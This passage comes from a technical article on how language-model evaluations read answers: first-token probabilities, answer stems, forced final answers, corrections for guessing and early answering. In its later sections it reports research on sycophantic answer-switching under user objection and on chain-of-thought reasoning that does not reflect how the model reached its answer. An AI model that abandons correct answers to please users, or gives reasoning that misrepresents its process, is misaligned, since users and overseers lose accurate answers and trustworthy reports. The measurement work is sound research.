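| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scores underestimated the small Llama models most. As a result, increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the score by 19.0 points when measured by first token, but by only 14.6 when measured by written answer. Part of the first-token gain came from larger models being more likely to start their reply with an answer letter.

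Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch between their most probable letter and their written answer, but did not eliminate it. On the survey questions, the mismatch fell for five of the six models. Showing an example of the desired format worked less well because the example ended with "Answer: C". The largest Llama 2 model then had "C" as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was told to begin with a letter, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

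A companion study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared how stable the two readings are when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. It tested four chat models on MMLU with typing errors, swapped words and reordered options. The written answers were clearly more stable for the three models whose two readings often differed. For Mistral 7B, whose readings rarely differed, the two readings were about equally stable.

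Google's Gemma 7B was the most extreme case. Its written answer and first-token reading differed on 56.8% of questions, and its accuracy was 50.8% by written answer and 30.2% by first token. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. Reading the probabilities at that token made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. For both Gemma and the smallest Llama 2 model, written answers also did better than a method designed to correct the first-token reading for a preference for particular letters.

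These are old models, and the mismatch shrinks in models that reliably follow the requested format. But a first-token reading can fail completely with newer reasoning models. In the preprint *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), six models chose among four or six candidates, and a program looked for every candidate's letter among the most probable next tokens. For four of the models, it always found all the letters. For a fifth, it found them all in 55.4% of cases with four candidates and 32.8% with six. For the reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, it never found them all in 425 attempts, because the model always began with a marker that opens its reasoning. That model's written choices were still usable.

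Excluding the unreadable cases can bias the results. For the partly readable model, Rastogi found that the share of complete readings varied between experimental conditions, so the remaining cases weren't a random sample. The readings also depended on the prompt's layout. For one model, moving the request for a letter from a separate user message into the existing one changed the probability of interest by an order of magnitude in at least 178 of 504 readings.

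### Scoring an answer to the wrong question

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a failure that rescaling hides particularly well. One model condenses a passage into a short note, and a reader that sees only the note answers a multiple-choice question about the passage. A forecasting model sees the note and the question, and must predict how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

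The prompt quotes the reader's question in full, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast comes after that. A program then compares how probable each of the five numbers is at the start of the reply.

In one example, the quoted question asks how a Japanese woman might have felt after visiting the United States, and the note gives the correct answer as A. Qwen3-4B, a small chat model from Alibaba, gave "A" a probability of 1.0 to the precision shown, while the five numbers had an option mass of $5.36 \times 10^{-12}$, about five in a trillion. When the researchers let the model write, it first answered the quoted question with "A", then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line. The program had read the probabilities before the model reached that forecast.

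Copying the answer from the note doesn't explain this behaviour. When the researchers gave the model 60 notes about unrelated passages, an answer letter was still the most probable token in 58 cases.

They then tested nine chat models on 64 questions, using one fixed note. The table gives the median option mass at the start of the reply and after the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

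| Model | Start of the reply | After the stem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | $8.1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0038 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0003 | 0.994 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.0001 | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.390 | 0.888 |

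All nine medians were below one half at the start of the reply and above it after the stem. The probability mass rose with size among the Qwen3 models, but even at 32 billion parameters the most probable token was not a permitted number for any of the 64 questions.

A deletion test showed that the line "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." made an answer letter the most probable token for the three smaller Qwen3 models. With the line in place, this happened on 95–98% of questions. Deleting only the line reduced the figure to zero, even though the lettered options remained, while deleting only the options left it at 67–89%. The result was less clear for Phi-3, whose figure fell from 98% to 50% without the line and reached zero only when the researchers also removed the options.

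### Missing spaces and shared first tokens

For Mistral and Falcon, the most probable next token was often just a space, because their chat templates end without a space or line break. After the missing space was added to the prompt, Mistral's most probable token was a digit on 63 of the 64 questions. Falcon's was the first token of one of the five permitted numbers, also on 63 questions.

Small differences of this kind can also affect ordinary benchmarks. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) in which how the space before the answer letter was treated changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

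Phi-3 had a problem that option mass can't detect. Its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gave all five numbers the same first token at the start of a reply, a marker for the beginning of a word. A program that reads only the first token can't distinguish 10 from 90, however probable that token is. The stem solved this for Phi-3 because it ended with a space.

An attempted fix can raise the option mass but make the scores useless, so checking the option mass alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues tried a published prompt that asks models to rate summaries from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each rating raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so every summary got the same score.

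### Does a higher option mass give better forecasts?

The researchers used 240 passages per model to test whether the stem improved the forecasts themselves. They rescaled the five probabilities and used them as weights to average the numbers into one forecast. For example, equal weights on 50 and 70 give a forecast of 60%.

One measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the forecast is higher for a passage on which the reader was right than for one on which it was wrong, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the three smaller Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.4929 at the start of the reply and 0.6152 after the stem. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.04 to 0.20. For Llama-3-8B, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

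The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. After the stem, the models' forecasts ranked the passages slightly better than chance. The stem also reduced the Qwen3 average Brier score from 0.4749 to 0.2544, but always forecasting 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.2500.

Restoring the option mass also didn't give the full improvement in ranking. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the mass above 0.999 on the three Qwen3 models, yet the AUC averaged over those models and Llama-3-8B was 0.049 lower than with the stem. Using the number that the model eventually wrote in a free reply gave an AUC 0.077 below the stem's, because the written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. For this task, a well-placed probability reading was more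 informative than the written answer because it could capture small shifts in probability among the five numbers that didn't change which one the model wrote.

### Low option mass is a warning, not a verdict

The preprint examines a method in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring how uncertain language models are. The method shows the model a question and its earlier answer, asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True". The models' replies usually began with an answer letter on MMLU and with "(A" or "(B" on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. In both cases, "True" was extremely improbable.

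The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. The figures are averages over the three smaller Qwen3 models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" rescaled against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" rescaled against "B", after a stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Rescaling the probability of "True" relative to that of "False" worked about as well as adding a stem to change where the probabilities are read, even though the median total probability of the two words was no more than $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ on MMLU and $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, both corrected scores beat all 14 of the library's own methods that Guo and colleagues compared.

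A little algebra explains why. Let $M$ be the combined probability of "True" and "False", and $R$ the share of it that belongs to "True". Then

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

$R$ reflects which of the two words the model favours, while $M$ reflects how likely it is to write either of them. $M$ can vary enormously between questions for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, $R$ alone had an AUC of 0.674, but the raw probability had an AUC of only 0.423 because correct answers tended to have a smaller $M$. Rescaling removes $M$, which helps here because the ratio between the two words' probabilities still carried information when both words were very improbable.

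In the forecasting task the five numbers were also rescaled, and their ratios at the start of the reply were no better than chance. The option mass was tiny in both tasks, so an evaluator couldn't have used it to decide which set of ratios to trust. Deciding that required comparing the score with what it was meant to predict.

A low option mass is still a good reason to check what the model was about to write. Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the most probable token and the free continuation, making sure the permitted answers begin with different tokens, and repeating the checks after adding a stem. These steps require access to token probabilities. Most of the experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, but size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. In Qwen2.5-72B, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in a million on MMLU.

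### Answers that score highly but never appear

The opposite also happens, where a correct answer gets a high score although the model almost never writes it. This is possible only with some kinds of score. The probability of a whole answer isn't one of them, because it is the chance that the model will write exactly that answer when sampled. If that chance were even 1%, the odds of 1,000 samples all missing the answer would be about 1 in 23,000, so an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a very low probability.

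The high scores in the study by Gekhman and colleagues come from scoring candidates by something other than their probability as a reply. "Volvo Buses" had a probability close to zero as a reply to the B58 question and never appeared in 1,000 samples. But it tied for first when the model judged each candidate, and the probe of the model's internal states ranked it first outright.

The share of questions with such a hidden answer drops only slightly, from 9% to 7.2%, under a stricter test. This test requires that no correct answer appear in the samples, that the reference answer have a probability below 1%, and that the probe rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

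Such answers appear only if someone supplies them. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and let the probe choose one, it was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When they added the reference answer to any list that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Multiple-choice tests also supply the correct answer.

The benefit depends on which score is used. With whole-answer probabilities, adding the missing reference answer never increased the share of questions on which all correct answers ranked above all incorrect ones. Of the three scores based on output probabilities, the one obtained by asking the model to judge each candidate was the best for every model and question type in the study. The gap between that score and the probe was much smaller for Llama 3 8B (14%) than for Gemma (57%). For some models, then, an evaluator can get most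 of the probe's result from output probabilities alone, by asking the model to judge answers instead of measuring how likely it is to write them.

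## Forcing a final answer

An evaluator who wants a written answer without having to search a long reply for it can force the model to give a final answer. The four common ways are an instruction, an answer stem, output restricted to permitted strings, and a second turn that asks for the final answer.

| Method | What enters the context | What the model can still write | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
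| Instruction | A request in the user's message | Anything | The model ignores it, or obeys and skips working that it needed |
| Answer stem | Words at the start of the model's own reply | Any continuation of those words | The model answers too early, continues with something else, or corrects itself later |
| Restricted output | Nothing | Only the permitted strings | The program records an answer even if the model was about to write something else |
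| Second turn | The model's first reply and a new request | Anything | The model ignores the request, or changes its answer because someone asked again |

An instruction works with any chat model, but the model can ignore it. A stem requires an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the model's reply, which companies don't always offer. In the preprint *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their stem experiment because they couldn't confirm that either model's interface allowed this.

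To restrict the output, a program removes every token that can't lead to a permitted string, rescales the probabilities of the rest and picks one. If the permitted answers are single letters and the program picks the most probable one, the result is the same as a token-probability reading at that point. A low option mass, meaning little total probability on the permitted letters, is therefore just as much of a problem.

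When answers are longer than one token, forcing a choice token by token can also select an answer the model was very unlikely to write. Suppose the permitted answers are "New Delhi" and "Boston". The model gives "New" a probability of 0.4, mainly because "New York" is a likely continuation, and gives "Boston" 0.3. The program picks "New" and must then add "Delhi", even if "Delhi" had a probability of only 0.01 after "New". The model was 75 times as likely to write "Boston" as "New Delhi" (0.3 against 0.004). Scoring whole answers avoids this error, and adding "I don't know" to the permitted answers at least gives the model a way to decline.

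An evaluator can let the model reply freely, then ask for a final answer in a second turn. In the preprint *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) ended their multiple-choice conversations with "Given the discussion so far, what is your final answer?" and a request for a single capital letter. The model may take the new message as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The preprint cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which the challenge "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time on average. A neutral request probably changes fewer answers, and an evaluator can check by comparing the final answer with any answer in the first reply.

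### Answer stems in multiple choice

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested stems on eight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 14 multiple-choice datasets that covered general knowledge, reading, common sense, science, mathematics and logic. They gave each model the plain prompt, added an instruction to answer only with one of the options, or started the reply with the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". In every condition, they took the most probable option letter as the answer.

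| Model | MMLU, plain prompt | MMLU, instruction | MMLU, stem | Average gain from the stem, all 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 25.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% | 3.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% | 1.8 |
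| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 3.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 7.3 |

Gemma-2-9B would rank last on MMLU with the plain prompt but ranks second with the stem. Both Gemma models normally begin their replies with "The", so an option letter was never their most probable first token on any of the four datasets where the researchers checked. For Gemma-2-9B, the instruction alone recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on MMLU. But it lowered the MMLU scores of four other models, whereas the stem raised the scores of all eight models.

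A stem doesn't always make the model start with an option letter. On MMLU, it raised the share of questions on which an option letter was the most probable token from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. Phi-4's score of 79.7%, the best in the table, comes from comparing the option letters with each other, although on most questions another token was more probable than any of them. If the correct letter had to be the most probable token of all, Phi-4 would score 37.0%. On a dataset about social situations, the stem reduced the share for Ministral-8B from 94.3% to 71.5%.

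The researchers claim improvements on all models and datasets, but their results include some losses. For example, Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a dataset of moral choices. They also compared ten versions of the stem and found that the wording usually made little difference, but some of these results can't be right as printed. Phi-4 scored 73.4% on a reading test with the default stem but averaged 87.2% over all ten stems, including the default, with a standard deviation of only 0.27 points. Zephyr's figures are out by a similar amount in the opposite direction, and the same pattern appears on two other datasets, so the researchers may have swapped the two models' results on all three datasets. The MMLU figures don't have this problem.

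A stem adds only about a dozen tokens to an ordinary first-token reading, so it still takes much less computation than a free reply. Cappelletti and colleagues compared the stem with free replies, which they classified using GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-70B and xFinder. The stem usually gave similar or better accuracy, but free replies did better on harder science questions and, for some models, on mathematics. They don't report how much time or computation each method used. They also compare overall accuracies, which can match even when the two methods give different answers to individual questions.

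### Answering before working it out

The stem in Lei and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect. They started each reply with "The answer is" and an open box, and counted only what the model wrote in the box. The table shows average accuracy for three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their separate reasoning modes switched off.

| Type of question | Ordinary reply | Reply started with the stem |
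|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open mathematics problems | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The two studies compare the stem with different baselines. Cappelletti and colleagues read a letter at the start of the reply in every condition, so the model couldn't write out any working first, with or without the stem. Lei and colleagues compared the stem with ordinary replies, in which the models could write out their working before answering. The stem prevented this. A stem can therefore give better results than a first-token reading without one, but worse results than a free reply.

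The size of the drop is less certain, because the stem runs also used smaller samples for some models, a different version of DeepSeek and a different way of running the largest Qwen3 model. The open questions were all mathematics, which depends heavily on written working. The drop might be much smaller for a question that needs only recall, like the one about Australia's parliament.

Some models did not simply complete the stem with a final answer. For one problem, Qwen3-235B put the whole calculation in the box: "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160". When asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, it answered "yes", compared the sizes, and then corrected the answer to "no". Later boxed answers differed from the original one in 6.3% of replies, although some of these differences may have been only in wording. DeepSeek left the box empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable in 32.6%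 of its replies. Evaluators who use a stem therefore still need a rule for coding such replies.

Instructions can cause the same loss of accuracy, but only if the model follows them. Lei and colleagues also told models to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The next table shows the results for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, no such instruction | Accuracy with the instruction | Replies containing only an answer, with the instruction |
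|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.9% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.4% | 44.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 96.2% | 0.5% |

When told to answer without showing their working, the 4-billion-parameter model was twice as accurate at arithmetic as the 32-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model kept writing out its working while the larger one nearly always followed the instruction. Reporting only accuracy would therefore make the smaller model look better at arithmetic than the larger one.

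### Failing to start and choosing wrongly

A forced answer can fail because the model doesn't start an answer at all, or because it starts one and chooses wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, separates these failures using logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Let $z(x)$ be the logit of token $x$, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of candidate answers and $V$ the correct one. Then

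$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in \mathcal{C}} z(v) - \max_{x \notin \mathcal{C}} z(x)$$

$$\text{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in \mathcal{C},\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

GateGap is the log-probability of the most probable candidate answer minus that of the most probable token that isn't a candidate. If it is negative, greedy decoding will write something other than an answer. ValueGap is the log-probability of the correct candidate minus that of the most probable wrong one, so it is negative when a wrong candidate is more probable than the correct one. A gap of 0.69 in either measure means that the first token is about twice as probable as the second.

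GateGap can be negative even when option mass is high. If four candidates each have a probability of 0.15, the option mass is 0.60, but a single token outside the candidates with a probability of 0.30 still ranks first and makes GateGap negative.

The experiments used artificial tasks in which the prompt contained the answer. In the two-key task, the prompt assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and the model had to give the first key's word. In the first-value task, the prompt assigned three words in turn to one key, and the model had to give the first. Both prompts ended with a stem such as "KEY1 = [". There were about 50 candidate words. Each row of the table covers 800 trials.

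| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors where it wrote no candidate | Errors where it wrote a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | Two-key | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | First-value | 256 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Two-key | 256 | 27.6% | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | First-value | 256 | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Two-key | 256 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
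| Gemma-2-2B | First-value | 256 | 80.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two-key | 2,048 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First-value | 2,048 | 0.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% |

Wrong candidates accounted for most of the errors in every row, although Gemma's 100% on the two-key task is based on only four errors. The preprint's text gives a range of 65–100% for the two-key task, which leaves out the chat model's 59.8%.

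The last two columns are shares of errors, so calculating how often a model named an answer also requires its error rate. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B got 89.3% of the two-key trials wrong and wrote no candidate in 35.0% of those errors, so it named no answer in about 31% of all two-key trials, even with the stem.

The two failures also respond to different remedies. In a separate run of the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B's internal states recovered the correct word in 74% of the cases where the model wrote a wrong candidate, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The same remedy raised Llama's accuracy to only 0.3% on the first-value task with 2,048 filler tokens, where Karim and colleagues found that the model no longer began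 an answer. The tasks are artificial and most of the models are small, so the proportions may not carry over to ordinary questions, but researchers can use the same two measurements there.

### The form and place of the request

Lei and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the same questions in three forms, using questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For example, they asked for the area of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal of $5\sqrt{5}$, once with four options, once as an open question, and once with "Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?"

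| Form | Correct | Replies containing only an answer | Replies with visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proposed answer | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open question | 52.6% | 0.0% | 90.1% |

These prompts contained no instruction to leave out the working. The model tended to answer directly when it only had to say yes or no, but never when it had to produce the number itself. The experiment covers only one model, but the same order appeared, on average, when the researchers compared different benchmarks across six models.

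It also matters where the opening words of an answer are placed. When Lei and colleagues put them in the user's message, Qwen3-32B averaged 83% on the two sets of open mathematics problems, about the same as without them. When the same words were at the start of the model's own reply, it scored 34%. The model can work through a problem before following a request in the user's message, but it has to answer immediately if its reply already begins with the opening words of the answer.

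Gupta and colleagues tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to abandon its answer when the user objects. The model answered a multiple-choice question, then the user argued for a wrong option and, in a later message, asked for a final answer. They put an instruction to reply with only a letter in either the original question or the user's objection.

The researchers compared two models on 36 questions that both had answered correctly before the objection. Moving the instruction from the objection to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B switched to the user's answer by 19.0 percentage points, but lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant ($p = 0.0059$). The individual effects are less certain, because Qwen3-4B's wasn't significant and Qwen2.5-3B's fell to 14.3 points when the researchers included all 42 questions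 it had answered correctly. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions.

In a follow-up with free-form answers, the researchers moved a sentence without changing its wording. This reduced switching by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. There is therefore better evidence that placement affects models differently than that it affects them in opposite directions.

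The placement of the instruction may matter partly because it determines whether the model discusses the objection before being asked for a final answer. In the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B's median reply to the objection was one character long when the instruction was in the objection, and 284 characters long when it was in the earlier question.

### Why a forced answer is weak evidence of knowledge

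A method that nearly always produces an answer does so even when the model doesn't have one. After the stem, Qwen3-4B gave a readable answer to all 2,000 open mathematics problems in Lei and colleagues' sample, but only 18.6% were correct. Its named-answer rate of 100% therefore doesn't measure how many problems it could solve. Its wrong answers don't show that it couldn't solve those problems either, since it averaged about 80% on the same two benchmarks when it could write out its working.

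Control questions show how often a method produces an answer that the model can't know. For factual questions, the evaluator can invent a country and ask where its parliament used to sit. If a stem gets a city for 98% of real questions and 97% of invented ones, the named-answer rate is a property of the stem. If free replies name a city for 80% of real questions and 5% of invented ones, naming an answer is much better evidence that the model has something to go on. (All these percentages are made up.)

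When the answer is in the prompt, the evaluator can remove it to create a control. Karim and colleagues replace "KEY1 = [apple]" with "KEY1 = [REDACTED]" and measure how often the model still gives the correct word. They warn that the visible marker tends to make models hold back more, which could make a method look more discriminating than it is, so they suggest comparing several ways of removing the answer, including deleting the line and covering the word with a mask of the same length.

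Reordering the options tests whether the model is choosing an answer or a letter. With four options, the evaluator can ask the question four times so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. A model that always picks "C" will be right once. One that guesses at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right all four times. But a model that picks whichever option sounds most scientific may choose the same wrong answer every time, so a stable choice isn't proof of knowledge.

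Repeated sampling reveals differences that greedy decoding misses. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question because a model that gives up its answer 20% of the time will usually appear never to do so under greedy decoding. A correct forced answer that appears in 19 of 20 samples is better evidence that the model has the answer than one that appears in 6, although a model can repeat a mistake consistently. If the answer is a single letter and the evaluator can see each letter's probability, sampling adds nothing, because the probabilities already show how often each letter would come up.

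### Correcting for guessing

With multiple choice, the evaluator can estimate how many correct answers were lucky. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = p + \frac{1 - p}{k}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$p = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 20%. A model that scores 25%, the chance level, gets zero, and one that scores lower gets a negative figure.

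The correction matters most when comparing forms with different numbers of options. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 78.9% on yes-or-no checks of a proposed answer and 77.8% on multiple choice. Correction lowers the yes-or-no score to 57.8% but the multiple-choice score only to 70–75%, depending on the number of options, which ranged from four to ten. The corrected yes-or-no score is closer to the open-form score of 52.6% than to the multiple-choice score.

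If the model leaves some questions unanswered, the evaluator should work from wrong answers. With $C$ correct and $W$ wrong answers to $N$ questions, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{C - W/(k-1)}{N}$$

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 four-option questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered. Guesses spread evenly over the options would be wrong three times for every time they were right, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 correct guesses. Subtracting those from the 40 correct answers gives a corrected score of 30%.

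All of this assumes that a model without the answer picks each letter equally often, but models often favour particular letters. This doesn't change the average score if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, because a model that always picks "C" is still right a quarter of the time. But if "C" is correct for 40% of the questions, the same model scores 40% without having any of the answers, and its corrected score is 20% when it should be zero.

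Control questions can help estimate $g$, the chance that a guess is right. If the model picks "C" on 70% of the controls and each other letter on 10%, and "C" is correct for 40% of the real questions and each other letter for 20%, then $g = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.34$. Replacing $1/k$ with $g$ reduces the estimate for a model with 40% accuracy from 20% to about 9%. This works only if the model's preference for letters is the same on real questions as on controls.

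The correction for guessing doesn't help when the model uses the content of the options to guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but can't choose between the other two, will score 50%, which the correction turns into 33%. It would then appear to know a third of the answers, even though it knows none of them outright. Asking the same questions without options tests more directly whether the model knows the answers.

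## Asking before, during and after reasoning

An evaluator can force an answer before a model has written any reasoning, partway through the reasoning, or at the end. If the answer changes, the text written in between probably affected it. A wrong answer at the start is harder to interpret, because the model may have had the right answer and failed to write it, or it may not have worked it out yet.

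### Early answering

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called early answering. The evaluator records the model's complete reasoning, cuts it at a chosen point, adds a request for the final answer and notes what the model writes. Lanham and colleagues repeated this with a cut after every sentence, beginning with a version that contained no reasoning.

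Lanham and colleagues give the example of asking a model what 5! equals. In its reasoning, the model first writes out the product 1×2×3×4×5 and then the result, 120. The evaluator keeps only the first step and asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 120, it didn't need to write the second step.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether models write their reasoning after they have in effect settled on an answer. They checked whether the answer a model gives before it finishes reasoning matches the one it gives afterwards, regardless of whether either is correct. Models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others, and larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

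A follow-up, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), measures how often a model that sees only part of its reasoning already gives the same answer as it does at the end. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the answers often matched early on and the match rate rose only gradually as the model saw more, so the later steps seldom changed the answer.

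Later studies often score early answers for correctness rather than agreement. The two can differ, because a model that gives the same wrong answer at every cut has perfect agreement but zero accuracy.

### Forced answers and free continuations

*The Detection-Extraction Gap*, a preprint from April 2026, compares early answering with letting the model continue from the same point. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They cut each model's complete reasoning at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%, and used both methods at each cut.

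To force a final answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open box, then generated one answer with greedy decoding. To get free replies, they added nothing, sampled eight continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. The table gives the results after a tenth of the reasoning, on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

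| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, free | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the largest gap on MATH-500, scoring 92.4% when it continues freely and 22.0% when it has to answer at once. It ranks first among the models on both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond with free continuation, but fourth on MATH-500 and last on GPQA-Diamond with forced answers. An evaluator who used only forced early answers would greatly underrate it.

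The gap narrows as the model gets further through its reasoning. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, the preprint reports a gap of 54 points after 10% of the reasoning, 9 points after 50% and about 5 points after 70%.

Some of the forced errors look like unfinished calculations. When forced to give a final answer for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, Qwen3-32B answered 50, although all eight free continuations reached the correct −50. Another problem defined $f(x) = 2^x$ and asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$. The correct answer was 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of $f$. However, 59% of the errors were outputs of one or two characters, which the researchers describe as random. Many correct answers to mathematics problems are just as short, so length alone isn't enough to identify the cause of an error.

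The wording of the cue also had a large effect on forced accuracy. On 100 problems, Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% across five cues, compared with 80% for free continuations. GPT-OSS-120B's ranged from 0% to 26%, compared with 94%. The researchers conclude that the gap isn't due to format, and no cue came close to closing it. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the cue, so a forced accuracy of 34% reflects both the model and the cue's wording.

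### Conflicting figures for Qwen3-32B

The preprint gives at least three figures for how often Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, recovers the answer when it continues freely from the first tenth of its reasoning: 70%, 75% and 82%. The 70% is the share of problems on which at least six of the eight continuations were correct. The 75% may be the average share of correct continuations. The 82% matches the model's accuracy with complete reasoning and may have been taken from that result.

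According to the abstract, forcing a final answer fails on 42% of the problems whose answers the model can recover. That percentage appears to use the wrong denominator, because the researchers count 208 failures, which is 41.6% of all 500 problems. If the model could recover the answers to 70% of the problems, or 350, forcing failed on 59% of them. With 75%, the failure rate would be 55%.

The 82% doesn't fit the count. It would mean 410 recoverable problems, but forcing gave a correct answer on only about 170, so at least 240 of the 410 would have to be failures. The forced scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers found a programming error in how they read the boxed answers, and for this model they estimated the number of affected grades from a pilot.

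### The total-variation bound

The preprint offers a short theorem about the gap. Let $P_{\text{free}}$ give the probability of each final answer when the model continues freely from a cut, and let $P_{\text{forced}}$ give the probabilities after the cue. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}}) = \sup_{S} \left| P_{\text{free}}(S) - P_{\text{forced}}(S) \right|$$

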